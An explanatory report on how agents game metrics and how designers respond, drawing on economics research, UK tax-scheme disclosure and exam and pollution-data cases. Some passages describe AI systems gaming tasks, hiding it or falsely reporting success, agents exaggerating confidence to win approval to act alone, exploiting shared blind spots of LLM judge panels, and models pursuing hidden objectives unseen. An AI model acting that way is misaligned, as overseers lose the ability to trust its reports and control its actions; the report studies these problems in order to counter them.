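Mixing rules works only when the cost of gaming is moderate. If each fake cost 0.4, the applicant would produce both fakes. If each cost more than 1, nobody would game even a single known rule. Geary and Gouk found the same pattern in three datasets on credit, fraud and house prices. An even mix of two published rules was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single rule at the gaming cost most favorable to mixing. The mix had no advantage when the cost was very low or very high. Adding more rules brought little further benefit.

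Pooling information doesn't defeat the lottery, because past results don't help predict the next coin toss. In the fraud simulation, the published mix was as accurate after applicants pooled their reports as before, while the hidden single rule had become less accurate than the mix. But the lottery works only if the rules have different weaknesses. A firm that tossed a coin to decide whether to pay typists by the keystroke or by the page would gain nothing, because a typist could fill pages with a single letter and do well either way.

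Randomization also treats people with identical records differently, so some deserving applicants will fail only because they drew the wrong rule. Björkegren and colleagues reject it because they think people should know how a system will judge them. Geary and Gouk reply that a single rule strict enough to deter gaming also turns away deserving people, often those least able to game it. Manheim adds that random weights match the designer's goal less closely than chosen ones, and that people may make less effort if the results seem arbitrary. The designer must also actually draw the rule at random, which an outsider may need to check.

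The designer can also wait to choose the weights until the work is done. Ederer and colleagues find that this can balance effort better than a coin toss, because an agent who concentrates on one task makes the designer more likely to pay for the other. But it also lets the designer favor particular people, or appear to. Manheim suggests removing that suspicion by committing in advance to a random draw at the end of the period.

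## Can a designer who expects gaming make it pay less?

A designer who expects agents to inflate a score can make gaming less rewarding by giving the score less weight. Decisions then become more accurate, but agents who can only raise the score by gaming will keep gaming as long as the score counts for anything. If agents can also raise their scores by honest work, the designer can sometimes combine several measures so that honest work is the easiest way to do well on all of them.

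### How much weight should an inflated score get?

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out the best weight for a designer who knows that agents will respond to it. Suppose a college bases scholarships on a test. Each student has a true ability η (the Greek letter eta) and would score η if nothing depended on the result. The college multiplies the score x by a weight β to set the award. Students can raise their scores through coaching that teaches them nothing useful, and they do more of it when each point is worth more:

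x = η + mβγ

Here γ is the student's gaming ability, and m measures how easy the test is to game. The formula follows if inflating a score by b points takes the student b²/(2mγ) in effort. The student gains βb, and the gain minus the effort is largest when b = mβγ.

The college wants each award to match the student's ability, and its loss is the average squared difference between the two. Suppose ability and gaming ability are independent, each with variance 1, and m is 1. The college can correct every award for the average amount of inflation, so only differences between students matter. Its loss is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from responding too weakly to real differences in ability. The second is the loss from rewarding differences in gaming ability. It grows quickly with β because a higher weight both increases the inflation and passes more of it on to the awards.

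| How the college sets the weight | β | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the test | 0 | 1.00 |
| Expects no gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A college that expects no gaming sets β at 1, because scores matched ability when nothing depended on them. It does no better than a college that ignores the test and gives every student the same award.

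Suppose the college notices the gaming and uses new data to re-estimate how ability relates to scores. If students were responding to a weight of β, the new weight is 1/(1 + β²). The weight stops changing when this equals β, at about 0.68.

At 0.68, the college makes the best use of the scores it receives, but those scores would be better if it relied on them less. Because 0.68 is the best weight for the existing scores, lowering it slightly makes the college's use of them barely worse, while the drop in inflation makes new scores more informative. At 0.68, the whole loss of 0.32 comes from the college's inability to tell ability from gaming. At 0.59, that part of the loss falls to 0.26, and using the scores too little adds 0.03.

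Students still inflate their scores in both cases, by 68% as much as under the naive rule if the college refits and by 59% as much if it commits. Most of the improvement therefore comes from refitting, and commitment reduces the remaining loss by only about 9%.

The loss comes from differences in how much agents inflate their scores. If all students had the same gaming ability, the college could subtract the same number of points from everyone and recover their true abilities, although the students would still have wasted effort on gaming.

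The best weight also depends on who does the gaming. On a shopping site, the worst sellers may be the most willing to buy fake reviews, which narrows the gap between good and bad sellers' ratings. The best weight can then be above 1, because the site has to magnify the remaining differences. If m is 0.2 and both variances are 1, the best weight is above 1 when the correlation between quality and gaming ability is below −0.4. Even then, it is lower than any positive weight at which refitting could settle.

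The case for a lower weight depends on what the designer wants. Skill at preparing for tests might predict success at college. When m is 1 and the two abilities are independent, the college should choose a weight above the refitted one if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what it wants to predict. Frankel and Kartik add that the result could also reverse if the designer values the effort that a higher weight encourages, such as studying. They consider only rules that multiply the score by a constant weight, so a more complicated rule might do better.

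In Björkegren and colleagues' experiment in Kenya, a disclosed rule was also more accurate when it gave less weight to easily changed behavior, although disclosing it still did some harm.

### Why a lower weight is hard to keep

Once students have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores are more reliable than that weight implies. Re-estimating the weight from these scores would give 0.74. If the college switched to 0.74 after the students had taken the test, its loss would fall from 0.29 to 0.26. But the next students would respond to the new weight, and the loss would rise to 0.37.

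Students who expect the college to switch will inflate their scores more from the start. An announcement that the test will count for less therefore works only if students believe it, and the college has a reason to break its word every year, because the low weight produces cleaner data, which make the weight look too low. The designers in Jehiel and Newman's model had a similar problem, because a working safeguard left no cheating for their successors to see.

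Competition makes commitment harder still. If many colleges use the same test, students' coaching depends on what colleges in general reward, and one college can hardly change how much students are coached. A college that gave the test too little weight would choose worse students than its rivals and get almost none of the benefit from reduced coaching. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing colleges to end up at the refitted weight. They suggest that a government could improve accuracy by intervening, and that colleges might do the same by colluding.

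The operator of a large search engine is in a better position, because website owners tune their pages specifically to that engine's ranking. The operator still has to resist using the extra information that a less sensitive ranking produces.

### Does refitting settle down?

A designer who starts with the naive weight of 1 and keeps refitting gets weights of 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, which approach 0.68 from alternating sides. If students respond fully to each weight, the corresponding losses are 0.31, 0.45, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.30. The third refit comes very close to the best possible weight, but the designer moves away from it because a higher weight appears to fit the data better.

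When gaming is easier, refitting may never settle. In this example, it settles only if m is below 2. If m is 3, the weight eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13, because the high weight causes so much gaming that the scores look nearly worthless, while they look nearly perfect under the low one. The loss alternates between 5.2 and 0.76, compared with 1 for ignoring the test. A constant weight of one third would lose only 0.56.

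Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general condition under which refitting converges. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcomes or the data. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the rule: changing the rule's parameters by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most ε.
- S is a limit on how quickly the slope of the designer's loss changes when the rule or the data change.
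- c is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the designer moves away from the best rule for the current data.

Refitting converges to a single stable rule if ε < c/S. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εS/c. If that ratio is one half, ten refits bring the rule about a thousand times closer.

If the data respond more strongly than this, refitting can go on forever. Suppose a shopping site counts customer reviews only when they predict quality. When it counts them, sellers buy so many fake ones that the reviews no longer predict quality. The site stops counting them, sellers stop buying fakes, and the reviews predict quality again. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar abstract example, in which the best rule flips between 0 and 1 and no stable rule exists.

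The condition also assumes that small changes in the rule cause only small changes in the data. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this as the main difference from models that start with what agents want. The assumption is doubtful when agents switch abruptly, like the typist who moves to another exploit as soon as the old one stops working.

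Even when refitting converges, it doesn't end the gaming. A rule is stable when the designer has no reason to change it, given data that agents have already manipulated. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated lender. Applicants can change some of their records, such as the number of credit lines they have open, without changing their chance of repaying. Each applicant shifts such a record in proportion to the weight the lender gives it. If the stable rule gives the record any weight, applicants keep manipulating it by the same amount in every round.

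The stable rule may still be nearly as good as the best rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε/c, so a designer gains little from commitment when agents respond only weakly.

A stable rule can also cause harm that doesn't show in the records. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose that two groups of borrowers would default at rates of 70% and 30% if the bank's forecasts had no effect, and that every point by which a forecast differs from 50% moves the actual rate 0.2 points in the same direction. Refitting then settles on forecasts of 75% and 25%, which match the actual default rates. The bank's records would show perfectly calibrated forecasts, with no sign that they had raised defaults in the riskier group.

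### When is honest work the best way to score well?

In the scholarship example, students can raise their scores only by gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider agents who can also raise their scores by honest work, and show when a designer can get them to choose it.

In their main example, a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. The student can study, which raises both marks, or can cheat on the test or copy homework answers, each of which raises only one. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Gaming raises either mark faster than studying does. But if the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of gaming adds 3, so the student studies. The student will still study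 as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

If an hour of cheating or copying adds 5 points instead of 3, no weighting of the two parts will make the student study. Cheating for 24 minutes and copying for 24 minutes raises the marks as much as an hour's study does, and leaves 12 minutes to raise them further. Requiring a good mark on both parts wouldn't help, because cheating and copying together raise both.

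In general, whether a designer can get honest work depends on how it compares with every possible mixture of other activities. If some mixture raises every measured feature at least as much with less total effort, the agent will do no honest work under any rule that rewards better results. If no mixture does, some rule will make honest work the agent's best choice, and a simple weighted sum is enough. The designer therefore fails only when gaming takes less effort for the whole set of measures taken together. Gaming may take less effort for each measure separately and still lose to honest work, as in the example where an hour of gaming adds 3 points.

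When reweighting can't work, the teacher has to change the measures or make gaming harder. Suppose supervising the test cuts the gain from an hour of cheating on it from 5 points to 3, while an hour of copying homework still adds 5. Honest study is then the student's best choice if the test counts for between 60% and 67% of the grade. The teacher doesn't need to supervise the homework, but has little room for error in setting the weights.

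Another solution is to add a third piece of work, such as an essay. If an hour of gaming adds 5 points to one mark and an hour of study adds 2 points to each of the three, studying earns more, 6 points rather than 5. An extra measure did harm in the earlier three-task example, but it helps here because the same honest work raises every mark while each exploit raises only one. If a single exploit, such as paying someone else to do the coursework, raised all three marks, adding the essay would make no difference.

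These results assume that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each mark and that students divide their time in the way that maximizes their grades. If students differ in their talent for cheating, there might be no single set of weights that works for all of them.

### How much do extra checks help?

A designer can also make gaming less rewarding by checking agents' claims in several ways. Suppose each of K checks catches a false claim with probability s, and the checks fail independently. A false claim then escapes all of them with probability (1 − s)^K. If each check catches half of all false claims, one check lets through 50%, three let through 12.5% and ten about 0.1%.

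Extra checks can deter gaming even if they don't catch every false claim. Suppose a false claim that gets through is worth 10 to the agent and takes effort worth 2 to prepare, and each check independently catches half of false claims. With one check, the expected reward is 5, so the claim is worth making. With three checks, it is 1.25, so the agent does better to make no claim, even without a penalty for being caught.

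Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, derives this bound for AI assistants that report on their own work, but overstates what it covers. Su presents it as a limit on the share of claimed successes that are false, but the proof limits only the chance that a particular false claim gets past the checks. The share also depends on how often agents try to cheat. If agents make 90 false claims and 10 true ones, three checks that each catch half of the false claims reaching them will let through about 11, and more than half of the accepted claims will be false.

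Su's own simulation gives little support for adding measures. Basing the review on one measure instead of several raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%.

The bound also fails if the checks share a blind spot. Suppose each check still catches half of all false claims, but one in five is of a kind that no check can detect. The checks fail independently on the rest. The table shows the share of false claims that get through.

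| Number of checks | Independent checks | Checks with a shared blind spot | Shared blind spot, once agents exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% | 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 100% |

After the first few checks, adding more of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Once agents learn which claims the checks miss, they can make only those claims, and the number of checks no longer matters. For example, programs that count a typist's keystrokes, words and pages would all give credit for pages of nonsense. A supervisor who read a few letters would add more protection than another counter. Su recommends that anyone using several checks state where those checks are not independent.

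AI systems that check text can make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. For each of 1,000 pairs, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

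Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to, using the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

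These were ordinary mistakes by models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody was trying to fool the panel. An agent that wanted to fool it could look for cases like the 51 that every judge got wrong. Better models may not remove the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

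More checks can also penalize honest agents. If each of ten independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and a claim must pass all ten, about 40% of true claims will fail. This reduces the expected reward for honest work too, which may cancel some of the deterrent effect.

### Can it be best to accept some false scores?

The most accurate rule sometimes lets agents falsify their scores. *Score-based mechanisms*, a preliminary draft by Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), models a designer who decides whom to approve and agents who can submit a false score at a cost that rises with the size of the lie.

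Suppose a college wants to admit every applicant with a true score of at least 60, and each applicant considers admission worth inflating their score by up to 20 points, but no more. If the pass mark is 60, anyone with a true score of 40 or more can reach it within that limit. If the college raises the mark to 80, an applicant with a true score of 60 can still reach it, but one with 59 would need 21 extra points and won't try. The college now admits exactly the people it wants, although everyone with a true score from 60 to 79 has inflated their score to get in.

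This works only if the college can set the pass mark high enough. If admission is worth 50, the mark would have to be 110, which is impossible on a test that stops at 100. With a pass mark of 100, everyone with a true score of 50 or more would falsify their score and get in.

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the college can do better by giving applicants who fall just short a small chance of admission if they don't falsify their scores. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and admitting someone below 60 does more harm the further below they are. The best rule admits everyone who submits 100 and offers applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 a chance that rises by 2 percentage points for each point above 50. An applicant with a true score of 55 would gain 5 by falsifying, because admission is worth 50 to the applicant and the lie takes away 45. A 10% chance of admission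 is also worth 5, so the applicant has no reason to lie. The college therefore admits about a tenth of the applicants in this range instead of all of them.

To achieve this accuracy, the rule makes even deserving applicants inflate their scores. Someone with a true score of 60 has to add 40 points to get in, and the college gains nothing from that effort. A college that cared about the wasted effort would choose a different rule, but it might still tolerate some falsification. In an example where Perez-Richet and Skreta count that effort as a loss to the college, the best rule leads one kind of applicant to submit a false score three-quarters of the time.

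The perfect result with a pass mark of 80 also requires everyone to be equally able to game the score. If some applicants could inflate their scores at half the usual cost, they could reach 80 from a true score of 40. An applicant with a true score of 70 who refused to lie would fail.

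## Who has reason to report an error in the metric?

People who work under a metric every day often find its errors before the designer does, as the typist at Lincoln Electric did. They can exploit an error quietly, or report it and lose the gain, so they usually need a reason to report it. Outside researchers who find the same error have no such gain to lose.

### What a report costs the agent

Suppose an exploit earns the agent g a month, and each month the designer has a chance h of discovering and closing it. The exploit then lasts 1/h months on average. When the designer closes it, there is a chance c that the designer can also tell who used it and imposes a penalty F. Keeping quiet is therefore worth g/h − cF on average. If the designer pays R for a report and doesn't punish the person who makes it, the agent does better to report when

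R > g/h − cF

Suppose a typist earns an extra 10 a month from idle keystrokes, and the firm has a 10% chance of noticing each month. On average, the exploit lasts ten months and earns her 100. If the firm then has a 50% chance of identifying her and would fine her 40, her expected penalty is 20, so she will report the error for anything over 80. If the exploit costs the firm 15 a month, the firm can expect to lose 150 by waiting, so it would save money by paying her slightly more than 80 to report the error now.

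Closer supervision lowers the price of a report. If the firm's monthly chance of noticing doubles to 20%, the typist will report for anything over 30. Doubling the fine instead lowers the price only to 60. Fining her 40 for the cheating she admits to raises the price from 80 to 120, so an amnesty can save the firm money.

The typist gains nothing by exploiting the error for a while and reporting it later. Her chance of being found out is the same every month, so if she prefers to keep quiet now, she will still prefer it next month. She would need a smaller reward to report the error if her conscience bothered her, and a larger one if she felt loyal to colleagues who use the same trick.

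### When rivals may find the same error

Now suppose other typists may find the error too, adding a 30% chance each month that one of them reports it first. The exploit then has a 40% chance of ending each month, so on average it lasts two and a half months and earns 25. After the expected penalty of 20, keeping quiet is worth 5, so almost any reward is enough to make reporting worthwhile.

This works only if the rivals would report what they find. If they would keep quiet too, the typist still needs a reward of 80 to report. With a reward of 30, all the typists report if they expect others to, and none do if they expect silence. The firm might therefore get reports without raising the reward by convincing its typists that someone else will report.

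Rivals who don't use the exploit may report it for nothing, because it puts them at a disadvantage.

### How a bounty can backfire

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of errors. Like hiring people to attack a metric, it can attract people who would otherwise never have looked for errors, but it also makes errors valuable. In the cobra story, people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, a clerk who helps write a firm's counting rules could plant an error and have a friend report it, if the reward were worth more than the effort. The firm would then pay to remove an error that existed only because of the bounty. It could exclude the people who write the rules from the bounty, but they may also be the best at spotting real errors.

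A bounty can also encourage people to hold errors back. Suppose it pays 100 per report, and a typist finds one flaw that allows five similar exploits. She earns 100 if she explains the flaw, but she could earn 500 by reporting the exploits one at a time, waiting for a narrow correction after each. Paying more for a report that covers a whole class of exploits would reduce this incentive.

Raising the bounty over time gives the finder another reason to wait. Suppose it rises by 20 a month, and each month there is a 10% chance that somebody else reports the error first. At a bounty of 100, waiting a month gives the finder a 90% chance of 120, which is worth 108 on average. The finder gains by waiting until the bounty reaches 180, even without exploiting the error in the meantime.

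### Britain's duty to disclose tax schemes

A designer with legal power can punish people for not reporting errors instead of paying them to report. Since 2004, British law has required promoters, who design tax avoidance schemes and sell them to taxpayers, to disclose certain schemes to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). HMRC defines avoidance as "using the tax law to get a tax advantage that Parliament never intended", which closely matches Jehiel and Newman's idea of a loophole. HMRC gives each disclosed scheme a number, which its users must put on their tax returns. Disclosure doesn't make a scheme illegal, and in 2012 HMRC still had no power to stop promoters from selling one. It can now order a promoter to stop promoting a particular scheme, and ignoring the order is a crime.

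According to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012), promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes in the first eight years, 1,733 of them in the first four. HMRC had previously learned of most schemes from tax returns, which arrived months after the end of the tax year. Disclosure let it act much sooner. On 5 March 2012, a promoter disclosed a scheme that used artificial property losses to reduce wealthy people's tax bills. The government announced a change in the law eight days later, and Parliament backdated it to the announcement.

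Parliament changed tax law 93 times in this period to counter avoidance, though the National Audit Office notes that it might have made some of these changes without the disclosures. In its own 2009 evaluation, HMRC credited the rule with £225 million to £650 million of extra revenue a year.

Promoters responded by redesigning their schemes. HMRC found 82 variants of schemes that used partnerships to create losses and 75 of schemes that paid employees through trusts. When a March 2007 law restricted the partnership schemes, promoters developed others based on tax relief for interest payments. Promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year in 2012, and the National Audit Office found no evidence that use of the schemes was falling. HMRC had begun to favor laws that covered a range of similar schemes, because narrow ones could leave room for variants and even create new loopholes.

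Large accountancy firms became less active in the market, and small specialists took over much of the business. This fits the reporting condition, since a large firm presumably has more to lose from a dispute with HMRC than a firm that exists only to sell avoidance. HMRC believed that most of the remaining schemes would fail in court, but proving it could take years, and users kept the disputed tax in the meantime.

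The penalties for not disclosing a scheme were trivial at first. By 2012, HMRC had secured only 11 against promoters, each for the original maximum of £5,000. Promoters usually had a legal opinion that their scheme didn't need disclosing, which counted as a reasonable excuse. If hiding a scheme brings in an extra £100,000 in fees, a £5,000 fine won't deter the promoter, even if it is certain. A £1 million fine, the maximum from 2011, would if the chance of paying it exceeded 10%. Tax Journal reported that a tribunal has since imposed a £900,000 penalty for a disclosure made six years late.

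Disclosures kept falling, and Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) counted 77 in the year to September 2013. This could mean that promoters were inventing fewer schemes or hiding more of them, and the official figures suggest that both happened. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) estimates that the tax lost to schemes sold to individuals fell from £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to about £0.5 billion. (A later method gives £0.2 billion for 2023–24, but it covers only years from 2015–16, so that figure can't be compared with the one for 2005–06.) Only 20 to 30 promoter organisations remained, but they often redesigned schemes to avoid the duty to disclose or denied that it applied. By the end of 2024, HMRC had used new powers to force the registration of 48 schemes.

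HMRC also found many users without the promoters' help. Its *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* shows the number of individuals HMRC identified rising from 24,000 to 41,000 in 2017–18. HMRC attributes the rise mainly to better detection, including live payroll data that revealed schemes promoters had hidden.

In 2025 the government proposed making it a crime not to disclose a tax avoidance scheme, with up to two years in prison. ICAEW's *Proposals to close in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, warned that advisers might then disclose too much. An adviser who could go to prison for failing to report, but faces no penalty for reporting needlessly, has good reason to report harmless arrangements, which HMRC would then have to sort through. The final package, HMRC's *Closing in on promoters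 of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025), leaves out the offence. It instead lets HMRC impose disclosure penalties without going to a tribunal and bans promoting schemes that have no realistic prospect of working.

When a promoter discloses a tax scheme, HMRC can now make the scheme's users pay the disputed tax up front. This removes the advantage of delaying payment, but it also gives promoters another reason not to disclose schemes.

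### Why reports become less honest when they trigger decisions

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyze a similar conflict. In their main example, an AI agent reports how likely its plan is to succeed, and the designer uses the report to decide whether to let it act alone. The agent also earns an accuracy score, which is highest on average when it reports the true probability. Under the Brier score, a common rule of this kind, exaggerating lowers the agent's average score by the square of the exaggeration. An agent that claims a 50% chance when the truth is 20% loses 0.3², or 0.09.

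Suppose the designer values success at 6, failure at -4, and withholding approval at 0. The designer should then approve any plan whose chance of success is at least 0.4. But suppose the agent values approval at 0.09, in the same units as the accuracy score. If the designer approves every report of 0.4 or more, any agent whose true chance of success is above 0.1 will gain by reporting at least 0.4.

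The designer can fix the approvals by raising the threshold to 0.7. An agent with a true chance of 0.4 would lose 0.09 by claiming 0.7, exactly what approval is worth. Agents with worse plans would lose more than approval is worth, so they don't make the claim.

| True chance of success | Report if the bar is 0.4 | Approved? | Report if the bar is 0.7 | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes, wrongly | 0.2 | No |
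| 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes, wrongly | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |

Lovén and Tarkoma call the higher bar the "reserve". It gives the designer the right approvals without making the reports honest, much as the college with a pass mark of 80 admitted the right students even though their scores were inflated. Every agent with a true chance between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. That is enough for the designer to approve them, but no one could work out from the reports how risky each plan was.

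A gentler rule preserves more information but leads to worse decisions. If the designer approves each plan with a probability equal to the reported chance, agents exaggerate by 0.045, except near the top of the scale. The designer can subtract this from their reports, but still approves a plan with a true chance of 0.2 about a quarter of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule like this is best for the designer. A rule that separates good plans from bad ones has to bend or jump somewhere, which gives some agents a reason to misreport.

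The probability of approval can rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. In this example, it can rise from 0 at a report of 0.4 to 1 at a report of 0.7, provided the rise is steep enough. If the designer can't make it that steep, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so a small shortfall causes little loss.

The reserve works for any mix of good and bad plans, but the designer must know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If that value is 0.16 instead of 0.09, a bar of 0.7 lets in every plan with a true chance of success of 0.3 or more. If it is above 0.36, no bar is high enough, because some agents with bad plans will claim to be certain of success. The designer must also observe outcomes to score the reports. Detecting exaggeration from outcomes alone is slow, since an exaggeration a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many observations to detect.

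If the designer charged the agent exactly what approval is worth to it, the agent would report honestly because it would gain nothing from being approved. Similarly, to get errors in a metric reported, the designer would pay the agent what it loses when the designer acts on the report, which is 80 for the typist. Alternatively, the designer can make the reports honest by promising that nothing the agent cares about will depend on them, but then the designer can't use them to decide whether to approve the plan.

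### Training AI models to confess

OpenAI's December 2025 work on confessions also separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its response. The confession lists the instructions and goals the response should have met, assesses how well it met them, and notes anything ambiguous. A reward model then scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.

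To see why the separation matters, suppose an AI system earns 10 for gaming a task and 6 for an honest attempt, and an accurate confession adds 2. The table shows what the system earns if it keeps the task reward after confessing, and what it earns if confessing to gaming cancels that reward.

| Behavior | Keeps the task reward | Loses the task reward by confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Games the task and confesses | 12 | 2 |
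| Games the task and hides it | 10 | 10 |
| Makes an honest attempt and reports it accurately | 8 | 8 |

If the system keeps its task reward when it confesses, its best choice is to game the task and confess, but if it would lose that reward by confessing, it does better to hide the gaming. Rewarding confession separately from the task therefore gives the developer more honest reports without reducing the reward for gaming, so a high rate of confession wouldn't show that gaming had fallen.

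To reduce gaming, the developer would have to use the confessions to correct the task. If the corrected task gave no reward for the exploit, an honest attempt would earn the highest reward. The correction shouldn't teach the system to stop confessing, as long as training never lowers the reward for a confession because of how the developer used it.

The reward model can penalize only omissions it can detect. For gaming it can't detect, the developer has to hope that a habit of honesty learned on easier cases carries over.

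*Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives some evidence that such a habit can carry over. Researchers trained models to make occasional mistakes on factual questions and then admit them when asked. They then gave the models tasks with a hidden objective to pursue without being caught, and the models tended to admit the objective when questioned afterwards. This is encouraging, but the researchers had assigned the objectives themselves and asked about them directly. A model that had learned an exploit during training might not recognize it as something to confess.

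The researchers deliberately trained models on the mistakes as well as the admissions, so that the models would learn to admit their own errors. But *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, a 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, reports that this also leads models to make more factual mistakes on questions like those used in training.

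## What happened when gaming was exposed in schools, cities and industry?

In four well-documented cases, gaming continued after somebody noticed it, and fell only when officials changed how they measured or who did the measuring. New York ended the inflation of school exam scores by having other schools mark the exams. Other corrections were less lasting. Chinese cities found ways to influence the outsiders who took over the measuring, and the error in Europe's new fuel test has grown since the test was introduced.

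### Exam marks in New York

In the 2000s, high school students in New York State had to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The pass mark was 65 out of 100, though some earlier students could graduate with 55. Teachers marked the exams at their own school, and they had to re-mark math and science exams that first scored between 60 and 64, just below the pass mark.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million of these exams, taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They looked for *bunching*, an unnatural pile-up of scores at a cutoff. If teachers mark honestly, the number of students changes smoothly from one score to the next, so 64 should be about as common as 65. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to predict how many students should have received each score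 near the pass marks. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 exams at each score from 60 to 64, but there are only 560 at each, and 2,200 more than predicted at 65. Teachers then probably raised 2,200 of the 5,000 near misses, or 44%, to the pass mark. The estimate from the New York data was also about 44%, and the raised exams made up nearly 6% of all those taken.

Innocent explanations don't fit the bunching at 65. Students couldn't have aimed for exactly that score, because only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. Honest re-marking would have lowered some scores as well as raising others. The city's tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, had no bunching. But the method can't detect a teacher who marks everybody a little generously, because that shifts the whole distribution of scores.

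The teachers apparently inflated scores more for their students' benefit than their own. In an experiment that paid school staff bonuses partly for exam results, teachers inflated 41% of near misses at the schools with bonuses and 44% at the schools without them. Inflation was also more common before the federal and city governments began judging schools by these exams. Removing the pressure on schools would probably not have stopped the inflation.

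The Wall Street Journal exposed the bunching on 2 February 2011, using data from a freedom-of-information request. Two weeks later, The New York Times published its own analysis, along with a state official's admission that the anomalies had been known for some time. In May, the state's Board of Regents banned re-scoring. In October, it ruled that from January 2013 teachers could no longer mark their own students' exams. New York City tried this early. In June 2012, about half of its high schools sent some exams to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. The table shows the share of near misses that teachers raised to a pass.

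| June exams | Marking rules | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with re-scoring | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central marking in the trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | About 0 | About 0 |

The June 2011 exams were the first since the newspaper reports and the ban, so the large drop that year could be due to either or both. The 2012 results are more informative because teachers in both groups of schools knew about the scandal and the ban. Those who still marked at their own school went on inflating about one near miss in eight, while inflation practically disappeared where teachers from other schools did the marking. The city hadn't assigned schools to the trial at random, but the two groups had similar exam results beforehand. Nobody knows whether central marking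 would have worked as well without the earlier ban.

Whether students gained from inflated scores depends on what the exams were for. Dee and colleagues couldn't identify which students' scores teachers had raised, so they compared students who scored around the pass mark before the reforms with those who did so afterward. They used students who scored safely above the mark to allow for other changes. They estimate that an inflated pass raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, though the second estimate is much less certain.

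When the inflation stopped, many students who would once have barely passed had to study more and try again. About half passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma, and roughly another tenth passed and went on to the advanced courses. About one in six never passed and left without the diploma that an inflated score would have given them. The rest, nearly a quarter, would not have graduated in either case. The correction made the exam a better test of knowledge and got some students to learn more, but it harmed those who dropped out. Similarly, when Romania put cameras in exam rooms, both fraud and poor students' access to college fell.

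### Air readings in Chinese cities

Chinese city leaders had more personal reasons to improve their numbers, because their promotion depended partly on meeting environmental targets. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, describes one incentive, a national award that from 2003 was open only to cities where at least 80% of days were "blue sky days", with a pollution index of 100 or less. The cities took and reported the readings themselves, so they could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

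Doubts about these figures spread after 2008, when the US Embassy in Beijing began posting hourly pollution readings on Twitter. American consulates in four other cities later did the same. Their readings were usually higher than the official ones. China's government tightened its air standards in 2012 and then automated the monitoring network, city by city. The automated stations sent their readings straight to the central government, and software raised an alert if one station's figures didn't fit with its neighbors'.

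Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and just after automation at 654 stations in 123 cities. They studied PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average after automation, and stayed higher for at least a year. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier, and the cities had not changed the instruments that measured PM10. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis with different weather data and statistical controls, and the result held.

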